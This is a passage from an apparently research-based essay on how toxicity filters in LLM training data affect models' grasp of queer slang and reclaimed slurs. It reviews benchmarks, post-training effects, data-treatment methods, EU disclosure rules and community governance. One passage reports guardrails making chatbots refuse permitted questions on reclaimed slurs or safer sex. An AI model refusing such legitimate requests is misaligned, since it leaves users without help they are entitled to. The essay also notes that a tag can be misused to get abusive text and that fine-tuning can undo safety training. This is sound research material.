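Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested whether models could define queer terms. They compiled a list of 118 terms and searched for them in 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. Of the 3,184 sentences they found, they discarded 1,833 because the term had an unrelated meaning, such as "bear" for the animal, and another 327 because the sentence was harmful or vulgar. The remaining 1,024 sentences cover 77 of the terms and make up the Slang-Q dataset.

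Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B each wrote short definitions. The researchers varied whether the prompt included an example sentence and whether it described the term as queer slang. They scored the results with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Every model scored 0.85 or 0.86 under every condition, while the reference definitions scored 0.91 against reworded versions of themselves. The scores were too close together to be much help in judging which definitions were right, so the researchers also read 200 of the definitions, 50 for each row below.

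| Model | Prompt | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term alone | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Queer slang, with an example | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term alone | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Queer slang, with an example | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Some errors on single terms were reasonable guesses. Claude defined "ace" as a great success, which is one of its meanings, and missed the sense "asexual". But Claude also invented a Chinese etymology for "enbian", a term for some non-binary people's attraction to one another, and Llama invented a meaning for "afab" (assigned female at birth).

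Llama still made some mistakes when it had an example. It explained "twimbo" as a blend of "twink" and "bear", when the second half comes from "bimbo". It also described "bi panic" as alarm at a threat to one's bisexuality, but people usually use it to joke about being flustered by someone attractive. If the erasure argument is right, we should expect gloomy misreadings like this, but the word "panic" explains the mistake just as well. Some otherwise correct definitions didn't mention that a term was reclaimed or could hurt people when outsiders used it, which is what a user most needs to know before repeating it.

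These models have clearly learned a lot of queer slang, whatever their developers filtered out. But Slang-Q contains little of the language that filters are most likely to remove. It includes only six reclaimed terms, which appear in just 71 sentences, and it excludes sentences with a hostile or ambiguous tone. Its most frequent terms include "slay", "bae" and "goat", which many straight teenagers also use.

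The study doesn't compare models that differ only in their filters, so it can't show what filtering does. It also tested whether the models had memorised the Urban Dictionary sentences, by asking them to pick out the original from altered versions. The estimated share of memorised sentences was 57% to 62% for Claude, 11% to 17% for the two Llama models and zero for Qwen, yet all four models scored similarly on their definitions. This is weak evidence that a model can learn the slang without having seen these sentences, though the models may have read them without memorising them.

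### Stereotypes before and after further training

A model can define "queer" correctly and still associate queer people with ugly stereotypes. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ adults about the stereotypes that had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 sentence pairs. One sentence in a pair might be "Most people who are queer are groomers", and the other would make the same claim about straight people.

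For each pair, the researchers added up the log-probabilities a model gave to the words that the two sentences share. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which this total is higher for the sentence about queer people. A score of 50 means no overall preference. The 20 models they tested averaged 66.5, and all scored above 50. These scores show that the models had absorbed stereotypes, but not that filtering was the cause.

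The researchers then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about LGBTQ issues and once on tweets. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, had predicted that text by queer people about themselves would help more than mainstream news about them.

| Training | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
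| No further training | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The last column, calculated from the published scores of individual models, makes the advantage of tweets look much smaller. Tweets produced a lower score than news for 14 of the 16 models, but they pushed half of the models below 50, so these models now applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. The average of 49.5 looks nearly perfect mainly because the scores above and below 50 cancel out.

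The experiment is causal evidence that adding text about queer people can reduce a model's stereotypes, but weaker evidence that the text has to come from queer people. Felkner and colleagues found the tweets by searching for bill numbers and hashtags such as #DontSayGay and #transrightsarehumanrights, so allies must have written some of them. Campaign tweets also tend to contradict stereotypes outright and are much shorter than news articles. The searches didn't look for reclaimed slurs, so the result provides little evidence about whether a drag routine would have helped.

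Two follow-ups from 2026 had less encouraging results. In one of them, *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) built a test from the experiences of 103 German-speaking queer people and also translated the original test. They then trained eight models further on a mix of newspaper articles and posts from queer-friendly servers on the social network Mastodon. The average score fell by about 10 points on the German test but by only 1.3 on the translated one, where it was already close to 50. One model's score on the translated test rose by 17 points.

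Very little of this training text came from the community. The 4.9-million-word collection included 2,208 Mastodon posts, which would make up less than 5% of it if they averaged 100 words. The researchers had also removed posts tagged as sexually explicit. They didn't test the posts and the articles separately, so their result doesn't show whether community text helps more than news.

Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, made a Dutch version of WinoQueer and asked 43 queer people which of its stereotypes were familiar in the Netherlands. The average score across models was about 50, the score an unbiased model would get. But some models preferred the stereotype in as many as 97% of the sentence pairs about transgender people and as few as 6% of those about gay people. A developer who looked only at the average could miss severe bias against trans people.

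### Failures that begin in post-training

The *WinoQueer* experiment supports another reply to the erasure argument, that a developer can repair the damage by training the model further. But post-training can also create new problems.

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, had models complete sentences that state a person's gender, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". Software judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often negative portrayals occurred for transgender and non-binary identities than for binary ones.

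| Model | Before post-training | Preference training only | Example answers, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The training data was meant to make the models helpful and harmless. Preference training alone narrowed the gap for both Pythia models. But the full training sequence, which is closer to how developers usually build chatbots, widened it for three of the four models and more than tripled it for Llama 13B.

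Each row starts from a single pretrained model, so corpus filtering can't explain the changes within a row. After post-training, the models often turned neutral stories into stories of rejection or hardship. In one example, an "out and proud bigender person" became someone "living a lie" and afraid of losing their job. The exact size of the gaps matters less than the fact that post-training could widen them, because the software might rate a sympathetic story about discrimination as negative and these models are several generations old.

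*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* argues that guardrails can suppress mentions of marginalised groups a second time, after the training data has been filtered. A chatbot may therefore refuse to discuss the f-slur even though it has learned the reclaimed sense, or refuse a question about safer sex that it could answer.

It is unclear how easily post-training can fill a gap left by filtering. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment suggests that post-training works better on concepts the model has already learned. If that holds for reclaimed slurs, it may be easier to teach a model when not to use a slur than to teach it a friendly use it has never seen.

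### Are people worse off?

The evidence is weakest for the claim that people are worse off. Respondents to the *WinoQueer* survey described harm from stereotypes in their own lives, not from language models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* argues that biased systems add to social stigma and force users to change how they write or hide who they are. Both effects are plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured effects on users.

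Suppose a gay teenager shows a chatbot a message in which a friend affectionately calls him the f-slur, and asks how to reply. A chatbot that has learned only the hateful use might tell him that his friend is bullying him. He might laugh at the mistake, or he might stop asking about that part of his life. If the message really were abusive, a filtered model could miss it, since Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising abuse. A developer would have to weigh these harms against the benefit to users who see fewer slurs. Some queer people would also rather keep their writing out of the training data.

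Researchers could test this by building two assistants that differ only in whether their training data included text with reclaimed slurs. They could ask queer people to use both for a few weeks without knowing which was which. They could then count misunderstandings, insults, and the times people gave up or reworded a message to hide that they were queer.

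## Ways to keep the text and limit the harm

Researchers have tried labelling text that contains slurs, hiding parts of it and rewriting it, as alternatives to deleting it or training on it unchanged. A developer can also treat some sources more leniently than others. Most of these methods still rely on a classifier to find the text, so the classifier's mistakes remain but have different consequences.

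The drag performer's routine shows how the consequences differ. She opens with "Good evening, my beautiful f-slurs", which scored 0.88 in the earlier invented example, and then jokes about her wig.

### Tagging

Tagging keeps a text and labels it with the classifier's rating. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two versions in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. One method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples that score at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of those that score below 0.1. The other, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." The researchers left a tenth of the toxic samples untagged so that the model would also train on such text as it normally appears. When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic tag before every prompt,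 and the model continues in the style it associates with that tag.

With this tag in the prompt, INST reduced the chance of getting at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts by 61%, averaged over four model setups. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%. But judging from the published figures, INST reduced it by only about 7% when the prompt had no tag. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave the tag out, or use the toxic tag to request abusive text.

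Prabhumoye and colleagues expected tagging to preserve a model's ability to recognise offensive text better than filtering would. Their results offer little support for this. Scores on four detection tasks rose by 1.3% with INST, a tagging method, and by 2.5% with filtering that replaced toxic samples with harmless ones. On a larger model, INST scored slightly higher.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tagged individual sentences, which worked much better than tagging whole documents. They used Detoxify to mark each sentence as "good" or "bad", then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. Filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity but harmed the model's general ability more than tagging did. However, the models had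 only 124 million parameters, and Detoxify was used both to assign the markers and to grade the output.

According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, Google used Perspective's scores to tag part of the training data for PaLM 2, a commercial model.

Tagging would keep the whole drag routine in the corpus, but probably with a label that calls it toxic. If the developer tags the 100 f-slur pages from the earlier invented example, instead of deleting the ones the classifier flags, they divide as follows:

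| Tag | Hateful pages | Reclaimed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30 | 32 |
| Non-toxic | 30 | 8 |

When the developer prompts this model for non-toxic text, it draws mainly on the pages in the second row, the same 38 that filtering would have left. The model was also trained on the other 32 reclaimed pages, but it learned to associate them with the word "toxic". Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective is biased against marginalised communities and that this bias could affect their method.

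In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) insert a warning marker at 5% of positions in text that a classifier rates as unsafe. A 600-token drag routine rated unsafe would get about 30 markers. While the trained model writes, software compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. If many drag routines were marked in training, this could steer the model away from writing anything similar.

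The researchers tested how often their models complied with harmful requests after further training on maths problems, which can undo earlier safety training. The rate was about 8% when the markers had been present from pretraining and about 30% when they were added only in post-training. This suggests that developers who use markers should include them from pretraining. But the requests covered many kinds of harm, so the test doesn't show how the models handle slurs.

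### Hiding or masking part of a page

Developers already remove parts of pages for other reasons. Reflection AI, for example, removed sensitive personal details from the pretraining corpus for its Beam model. A filter that removes single tokens could do the same with a slur and keep the rest of the page.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this on medicine. The researchers wanted to limit models' knowledge of medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program. They then tried two methods. Removal replaces each medical token with a blank marker, while loss masking leaves the token visible but doesn't train the model to predict it.

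Both methods reduced ability in biology less than deleting whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. After removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents weakened it much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

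The main advantage would carry over to slurs, because the jokes about the wig would stay in the corpus even if the greeting didn't. Other parts of the result carry over less well. A developer who filters out medicine wants the model not to know about it, but a chatbot that never uses the f-slur still needs to understand a user who does. Removal would leave "Good evening, my beautiful" followed by a blank, so the model would learn nothing about the reclaimed use.

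Labels are also harder to get right for slurs than for medical text, because even people from the groups concerned often disagree about them. The medical classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when the researchers deliberately added errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Their remedy for a weak classifier is to lower the threshold until it catches nearly everything, then train a larger model to make up for the lost text. For slurs, this would also hide most reclaimed uses.

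In another of the paper's tests, models trained on the filtered text could still tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained with every slur hidden might similarly detect that a message contains a slur without being able to tell whether the message is friendly.

Loss masking is more promising for slurs, and Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested it on toxic text. They took a nearly finished version of Olmo-1B and replaced about 5% of its last four billion training tokens with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. In the masked version, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

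$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \ln p_i$$

This is the loss defined earlier, without the averaging and with a mask $m_i$ that is 0 if the classifier flagged the sentence containing token $i$ and 1 if it didn't. The model still processes a flagged sentence but isn't trained to predict it. It is trained to predict the unflagged text that follows, which is easier if it represents the flagged sentence's meaning.

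For the drag routine, the model would read the greeting and then learn to predict the jokes that follow. It could learn that the f-slur sometimes opens a friendly comedy act without being trained to produce the word. The method would suit a developer who thinks a chatbot has no standing to use reclaimed slurs but should understand people who do. It would be less useful for a one-line chat message, because nothing follows the slur.

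The masked models recognised toxic comments better than both the original Olmo model, which was not trained on the added Reddit posts, and a model trained on those posts without masking. They also wrote significantly less toxic text than the model trained without masking, although the original Olmo model wrote the least. Adding only the harmless sentences from Reddit didn't improve recognition, so the toxic ones must have helped. The masked models kept these advantages after a short round of post-training.

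Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving flagged tokens a high probability. They applied the penalty only to sentences that scored above 0.99, because penalising doubtful sentences made the model slightly worse. The penalty is riskier than masking for community text, because wrongly penalising a friendly greeting trains the model not to write it, whereas masking it only means the model isn't trained to write it.

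The masking covered every sentence that scored above 0.0001, or 54% of the added Reddit text. Even Dolma's stricter threshold of 0.0004 would have removed roughly a third of its web text, so masking a whole corpus at 0.0001 could deprive a model of practice on at least that share. The test also measured only whether a model could tell toxic comments from harmless ones, not whether it could recognise a reclaimed slur.

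### Rewriting

Rewriting keeps a page's subject but changes its words. *Toxicity of the Commons* proposes it only for the worst pages in a corpus of mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. Its classifier, Celadon, scores a text from 0 to 3 on each of five subjects: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The total decides the treatment:

| Total score | Treatment |
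|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3, all from one subject | Add a content warning |
| 4 to 6 | Add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Rewrite |

The pipeline rewrites a text only if it scores on at least three subjects, since no subject can contribute more than 3 points. A page that expressed extreme hatred of gay people and called for violence against them would total 6 and get only a warning. The researchers deliberately chose this lenient rule to preserve historical text.

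Celadon might also give the drag routine a low score and leave it unchanged, if it learned to rate texts as the human annotators did. They ignored slurs because the researchers wanted to detect biased beliefs instead of particular words. In one set of old newspapers, for example, the b-word always referred to a female animal.

Content warnings can explain how a slur is being used, which a numerical tag such as "toxicity: 0.5" can't. Llama 3.1 writes each warning without seeing Celadon's scores, and may conclude that the text isn't toxic. It could write, for example, that a performer is using a slur affectionately with her own audience. It is doubtful that it would do so reliably, because explaining reclamation to a Llama 3.1 model made it worse at recognising reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's test. The Celadon paper doesn't train a model on the treated text, so the effect of training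 on it is unknown.

*Detoxification for LLM* did train models on rewritten text. Its researchers first trained a small model on hate speech. A larger model then rewrote each hateful statement, while software reduced the probability of words that the small model favoured more than the larger one did. The software produced several rewrites and picked the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \lambda(1 - t) + (1 - \lambda)s$$

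Here $t$ is the rewrite's toxicity according to Detoxify, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much each counts. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5. A candidate that leaves the drag performer's greeting unchanged, with a toxicity of 0.88 and a similarity of 1, scores 0.56. Another candidate, "Good evening, my beautiful friends", has a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.87, so it ranks higher, with a score of 0.93. Any rewrite with a toxicity of 0.01 would score higher than the original as long as its similarity was above 0.13. The formula lowers the original's score because of the slur, but doesn't account for what the slur meant to the audience.

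The researchers then trained existing models further on the rewritten statements. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. Most of the improvement came from suppressing words, since asking for a polite rewrite lowered the rate only to 48%. The trained models also wrote more repetitively, and the variety of GPT2-XL's two-word combinations fell by about half. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting can weaken "the original tone, style, and fine-grained semantics", including sarcasm. A reclaimed slur depends on those qualities, so rewriting removes the reclaimed use even though the page stays in the training data.

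Maini and colleagues rewrote text on a much larger scale, producing over 100 billion tokens. A language model and a smaller classifier each rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers used the higher rating. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations for middle-school pupils. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. The researchers also turned these dialogues into moral lessons.

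The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after further training on maths. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model less safe than not filtering at all, which is a good argument against simple deletion. However, before the maths training, every version with safety post-training refused nearly all the requests, so the benefit matters most for published models that other people will train further.

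The rating instructions would lead to harsh ratings for community text. They list slurs under a rating of 4, although the rater should also consider context and tone. If the drag routine got a 4, it could be rewritten as a dialogue in which someone asks for a slur and an assistant explains why that is harmful. A model would then learn that the greeting was harassment. The safer-sex guide would probably get at least a 3 for its explicit content, and a version for 12-year-olds might leave out the blunt sentences that made it useful.

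Rewriting can also change facts. One example in the paper turns the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The published part of the conversation doesn't include the city or the year, and it adds a detail that isn't in the caption, that the victims were hanging from trees.

### Treating sources differently

A developer can also be more lenient with some sources, since a single threshold affects some far more than others. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, 18% of the samples from one collection of books scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with less than 1% of those from Wikipedia. Different sources may also need different classifiers. *Toxicity of the Commons* presents Celadon, which was built partly because an existing classifier gave higher scores to historical text with many capital letters and gave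 too much weight to words such as "army".

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a paper on a tool for preparing post-training data, recommends setting separate thresholds by subject. The tool's filter normally accepts text that scores below 0.1 on Detoxify, rejects text above 0.5 and can send anything in between to a language model. For clinical, legal and social-science text, the paper suggests raising the lower threshold to 0.2. This avoids some unnecessary checks, but text with high scores is still rejected. The line that scored 0.30 in the safer-sex guide would still go to the language model, and the drag performer's greeting, at 0.88, would still be removed. To keep pages like hers, a developer would have to raise the upper threshold for the sites they come from.

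An allowlist goes further by exempting chosen sites from the filter, such as queer magazines, sexual health charities and performers' own pages. In the invented example, 79% of the pages left after filtering were hateful. If every reclaimed page came from a listed site, all 40 would stay and the hateful share would fall to 43%. If the list covered only half of the 32 reclaimed pages that the classifier flagged, the share would be 56%. The benefit depends on how many sites the list covers and who chooses them.

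The drag routine is posted on a bar's website, which the compilers of such a list could easily miss. A listed forum may also contain abuse from visitors or between members.

No published experiment seems to have exempted queer sites from a filter and measured the effect on a model. The nearest evidence comes from studies that added text. Felkner and colleagues reduced stereotypes in most of their models by training them further on tweets about LGBTQ issues, though some overshot. Adding text without choosing it carefully can do harm. Wang and colleagues' unmasked model produced significantly more toxic text after training on a mixture of Reddit posts that had failed the filter.

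### The drag routine under each method

The table assumes that the classifier wrongly flags the greeting. It lists removal and masking separately because they treat the slur so differently.

| Method | What the model sees | What it learns about the f-slur | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The whole routine, labelled toxic | The reclaimed use, as an example of toxicity | Scoring the corpus | The label is wrong, or users leave it out of the prompt |
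| Removing tokens | The routine with a gap in the greeting | Nothing | Training and running a token classifier | Later jokes lose their context |
| Masking | The whole routine | How to understand it, but not to write it | Scoring the corpus, and processing text the model doesn't learn to write | Too little text follows the slur |
| Rewriting | "Good evening, my beautiful friends" and the jokes | Nothing | Running a language model on every flagged text | Tone and facts change |
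| Allowlist | The whole routine, if the bar's site is listed | How to understand it and write it | People's time to find and check sites | The list misses the bar |

Rewriting is likely to need the most computing, because rewriting a text takes longer than labelling it. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, one processor took 205 minutes to label 100,000 samples with Llama 3.1 and 5 minutes with Celadon. At those speeds, labelling a billion samples would take about 34,000 hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon. Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring a corpus for tags takes little computing compared with pretraining, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model being trained.

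A developer could also combine an allowlist with masking, by keeping pages from chosen community sites but not training the model to write the slurs in them. The model would then see reclaimed uses in context, and mistakes in the list would do less harm because any slurs in abusive posts on those sites would be masked too. This approach would not suit every application, but it seems the best of these options for a general chatbot. It would also take little computing to test. Each of Wang and colleagues' runs took at most 144 processor-hours, and researchers could repeat the experiment with community text.

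## Who should decide

A developer who wanted to exempt queer sites from a filter, or to mask the slurs on them, would need someone to choose the sites and judge the slurs. Developers now make nearly all these choices themselves, and many publish little about them. A few projects have let outsiders choose sources and adjust filters.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how disclosure changed across the 55 reports they surveyed. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text. After Bender and colleagues published their criticism in 2021, some teams released their filters and the resulting text for others to study. More recent reports often follow standard documentation templates but describe filtering only in general terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found few attempts to check whether filters remove more text by or about minorities. They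 name Dolma's team as the exception because it tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

Disclosure about pretraining has declined unevenly in newer reports. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria for such disclosure, using reports they found up to August 2026. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it in the same family, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On data processing, which includes filtering, later releases lost a point 13 times and gained a point nine times. Meta's Llama lost all three of its processing points with Llama 2 and regained them with Llama 3.1.

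For 27 of the releases, developers had published the model but little of the data or code behind it. Only 14 of the 27 earned the point for explaining the purpose of their data processing, and only ten earned the point for explaining their methods. All 14 of the more open projects earned both points. The criteria cover processing in general, so the scores don't show how many reports list the words a filter looks for. The audit also leaves out models that developers offer only as a service.

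### What EU law asks about filters

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. An early outline of the form, the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), would have covered slur filters. It called for a description of any content developers deemed "unwanted" and how they removed it, for example with word lists or classifiers. AI companies had already objected in a consultation to disclosing "specific data treatment processes".

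The European Commission's final form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is much narrower. Developers only have to describe in general terms how they remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material. The form excludes "data selection practices", which probably include most quality filters. A developer who deletes every page containing the f-slur doesn't have to report it there, because using the word is not in itself illegal. According to the notice, the form protects confidential information about how developers curate their data.

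Answers to other questions on the form could reveal a little more. A developer who uses only part of a large public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, has to give the "general approach to selecting those parts". One who crawls the web directly has to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or fewer for a small company. A drag bar's website is unlikely to be on that list. The Commission also recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. The drag performer might learn that the bar's site was in the corpus, but not that a filter had deleted her routine.

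Few developers complied at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

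Even if a developer complied fully, no one would learn which lawful pages it had removed. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* describes a fuller form, proposed by Open Future and Mozilla, with separate sections on the diversity of the data and how developers process it. Even the January wording would have been a real improvement, especially if it had also covered how much text each filter removed.

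### How native speakers set the filters for ROOTS

BigScience, a year-long research project that began in May 2021 and had more than a thousand participants, probably went furthest in sharing decisions about training data. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project built the 1.6-terabyte corpus for its BLOOM model. About 62% of the corpus came from sources that participants chose and documented, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The other 38% came from a web crawl, which BigScience added because it was short of text and wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models.

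Native speakers of 13 languages chose the crawl's filter thresholds for their own languages, using a tool that showed which documents a setting would remove. Together, the filters removed 5% of Basque documents, 17% of English ones and 49% of Bengali ones.

Native speakers also edited the lists of flagged words. They were told to keep only words "systematically used in a sexual context" and associated with pornography, and to remove any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. The f-slur would come off such a list both as an insult and as a word for gay men. The drag routine and the safer-sex guide would pass this filter, but so would the hateful forum post. BigScience was targeting pornographic spam, and the filter removed only about 1% of documents in each language.

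Letting people see what a filter deletes can help them catch large errors. One rule was meant to remove repeated menus, but it also deleted much of the text of a site's articles because the same articles appeared at several addresses. Participants noticed this in examples of the deleted text and changed the rule, and the dataset grew from 7 to 134 megabytes.

Nominating a site didn't guarantee it a place in the corpus. BigScience began with 614 web domains and obtained text from 539 of them. Further cleaning left 147 datasets. One rule dropped any domain with less than two megabytes of text, or roughly 350,000 English words. A bar's website would almost certainly have less than that. A developer who let queer groups nominate sites would have to waive rules like this one for the nominations to have much effect.

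The participants represented languages, and none were there specifically to represent queer people. Laurençon and colleagues admit that the corpus still over-represents "privileged voices". They also didn't compare BLOOM with a model for which engineers alone had set the filters, so ROOTS shows that sharing these decisions is practical, but not that it produces a better model.

According to *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience also had the longer-term aim of creating an international data governance structure that gives priority to the people who hold rights in the data. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) propose a Data Stewardship Organization in which developers, rightsholders and others would manage language data together. Individuals and communities would have a right "to meaningfully control the inclusion of their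 language data". Jernite and colleagues also warn that whoever writes the rules first tends to protect their own interests.

### Datasets made with queer speakers

Queer groups do not seem to have set the filters for any large text corpus. They have helped make small collections of recorded speech, which raise many of the same questions. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, compared two of these collections with six general speech datasets. The largest general dataset, Common Voice, is open to anyone with a microphone, but none of its 94,911 speakers openly identified as transgender or non-binary. An open invitation can evidently miss a group completely, perhaps because people don't feel safe labelling themselves.

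The two queer datasets handle access differently. MAGES contains speech from 14 people who don't identify within the gender binary, and anyone who wants to use it must first meet the lead researcher and explain their plans. A Palette of Transmasculine Voices, with 20 speakers, is free to download but meant for clinical uses such as voice coaching. A developer can't meet every author on the web, but could negotiate similar terms with a queer magazine or archive.

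*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, proposes dividing the decisions between the group and its individual contributors. The group would settle the project's goals and the kind of speech it collects. Each contributor would decide how to take part, how to be credited and whether to withdraw their data. Applied to text, a panel might decide how a filter should treat reclaimed slurs, while each author decided whether to allow their own pages in the corpus. The developer would have to record where every page came from and remove withdrawn pages before the next training run, though models already trained on those pages would still have learned from them.

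### What each candidate would bring

| Who decides | What they know | What they answer for | How they fail | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The filters, their cost and the model's behaviour | The finished product | Has little reason to notice lost community text | Publish the filters and samples of removed text |
| Standards body | How filters compare on the same test | The quality of its tests | Its mistakes spread to every corpus | Run the tests and publish error rates |
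| Community organisation | What the words mean to its members | Its members' interests | Speaks for people it doesn't include | Pay a panel and accept its decisions |
| Individual author | What they meant and what risks they face | Their own text | Can't speak for the group | Track sources and honour refusals |
| State | The law | Legal rights and public safety | May itself be hostile to the group | Report its filtering and remove illegal text |

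Developers have already relied on two unofficial standards, Shutterstock's word list and Perspective API. Both were free and ready to use, but developers who used them inherited their mistakes about queer language. An official body could reduce this risk by publishing a test instead of a list. The test might include drag routines, safer-sex guides and hateful posts, and developers would report separate error rates for each. The body would still need people to label the pages, so it would have to decide whose judgement to use.

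A state can force developers to disclose their filters, which none of the others can do, but it is a poor choice for deciding which lawful text stays. A government that criminalises gay sex has no reason to protect a safer-sex guide for gay men, and even a friendly government may lose the next election to a hostile party.

Some writers want communities to have real power over these decisions. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) calls for communities to decide how developers use their language data, and for developers to credit and pay them. Ungless and colleagues object that researchers often ask marginalised people only for feedback and don't pay them fairly. They suggest learning from the Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement, which holds that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. That approach is harder to apply to queer people, because they have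 no equivalent of the councils or governments that can grant or refuse permission on behalf of many Indigenous peoples.

A community panel could take little time, since it wouldn't have to read the whole corpus. If six people each read 1,000 sampled pages at two minutes per page, they would need 200 hours in total. The developer could then use their judgements to set thresholds or edit a word list, as BigScience did. Recruiting people may be harder. Of the 54 who signed up for the study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues, only 21 completed it. A panel can also be unrepresentative. Queer in AI would be an obvious partner, but most of its members come from the Global North and speak English, as Sheppard and colleagues note in their framework.

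### When members disagree

Members of a group often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a panel needs a rule for turning their opinions into a decision. The choice of rule can matter more than who is on the panel.

Suppose a panel of $n$ people is judging a page that contains the f-slur, and each of them would remove it with probability $p$. If a single objection is enough to remove the page and the members judge independently, the chance of removal is

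$$P_{\text{veto}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

When Chance and colleagues' annotators imagined an in-group author, 29% of their answers called for flagging an f-word post. If each member of a six-person panel had a 29% chance of voting to remove a page, and any one member could veto it, the panel would remove the page 87% of the time. If removal required at least four votes, that would fall to 6%. Real panellists don't judge independently, and allowing for the modest agreement in the study changes these figures to about 75% and 14%. Under the veto rule, adding members to make the panel more representative would also make it remove more.

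The argument for a veto is that someone who has been beaten up by people shouting a slur has more at stake than someone who merely enjoys using it. But removal can harm people too, as the annotators for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* pointed out. If the drag performer loses her routine, she is also one of "those harmed", and giving only one side a veto ignores the harm to the other. A narrower veto is easier to defend. For example, people could have the right to remove pages that insult them by name.

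A majority vote avoids near-total removal, but it can override minorities within the group. On a panel of mostly cisgender gay men, trans people could lose every vote, even on slurs aimed at them. A developer could reserve seats for trans people or require a majority in each subgroup, although the second rule comes close to giving each subgroup a veto.

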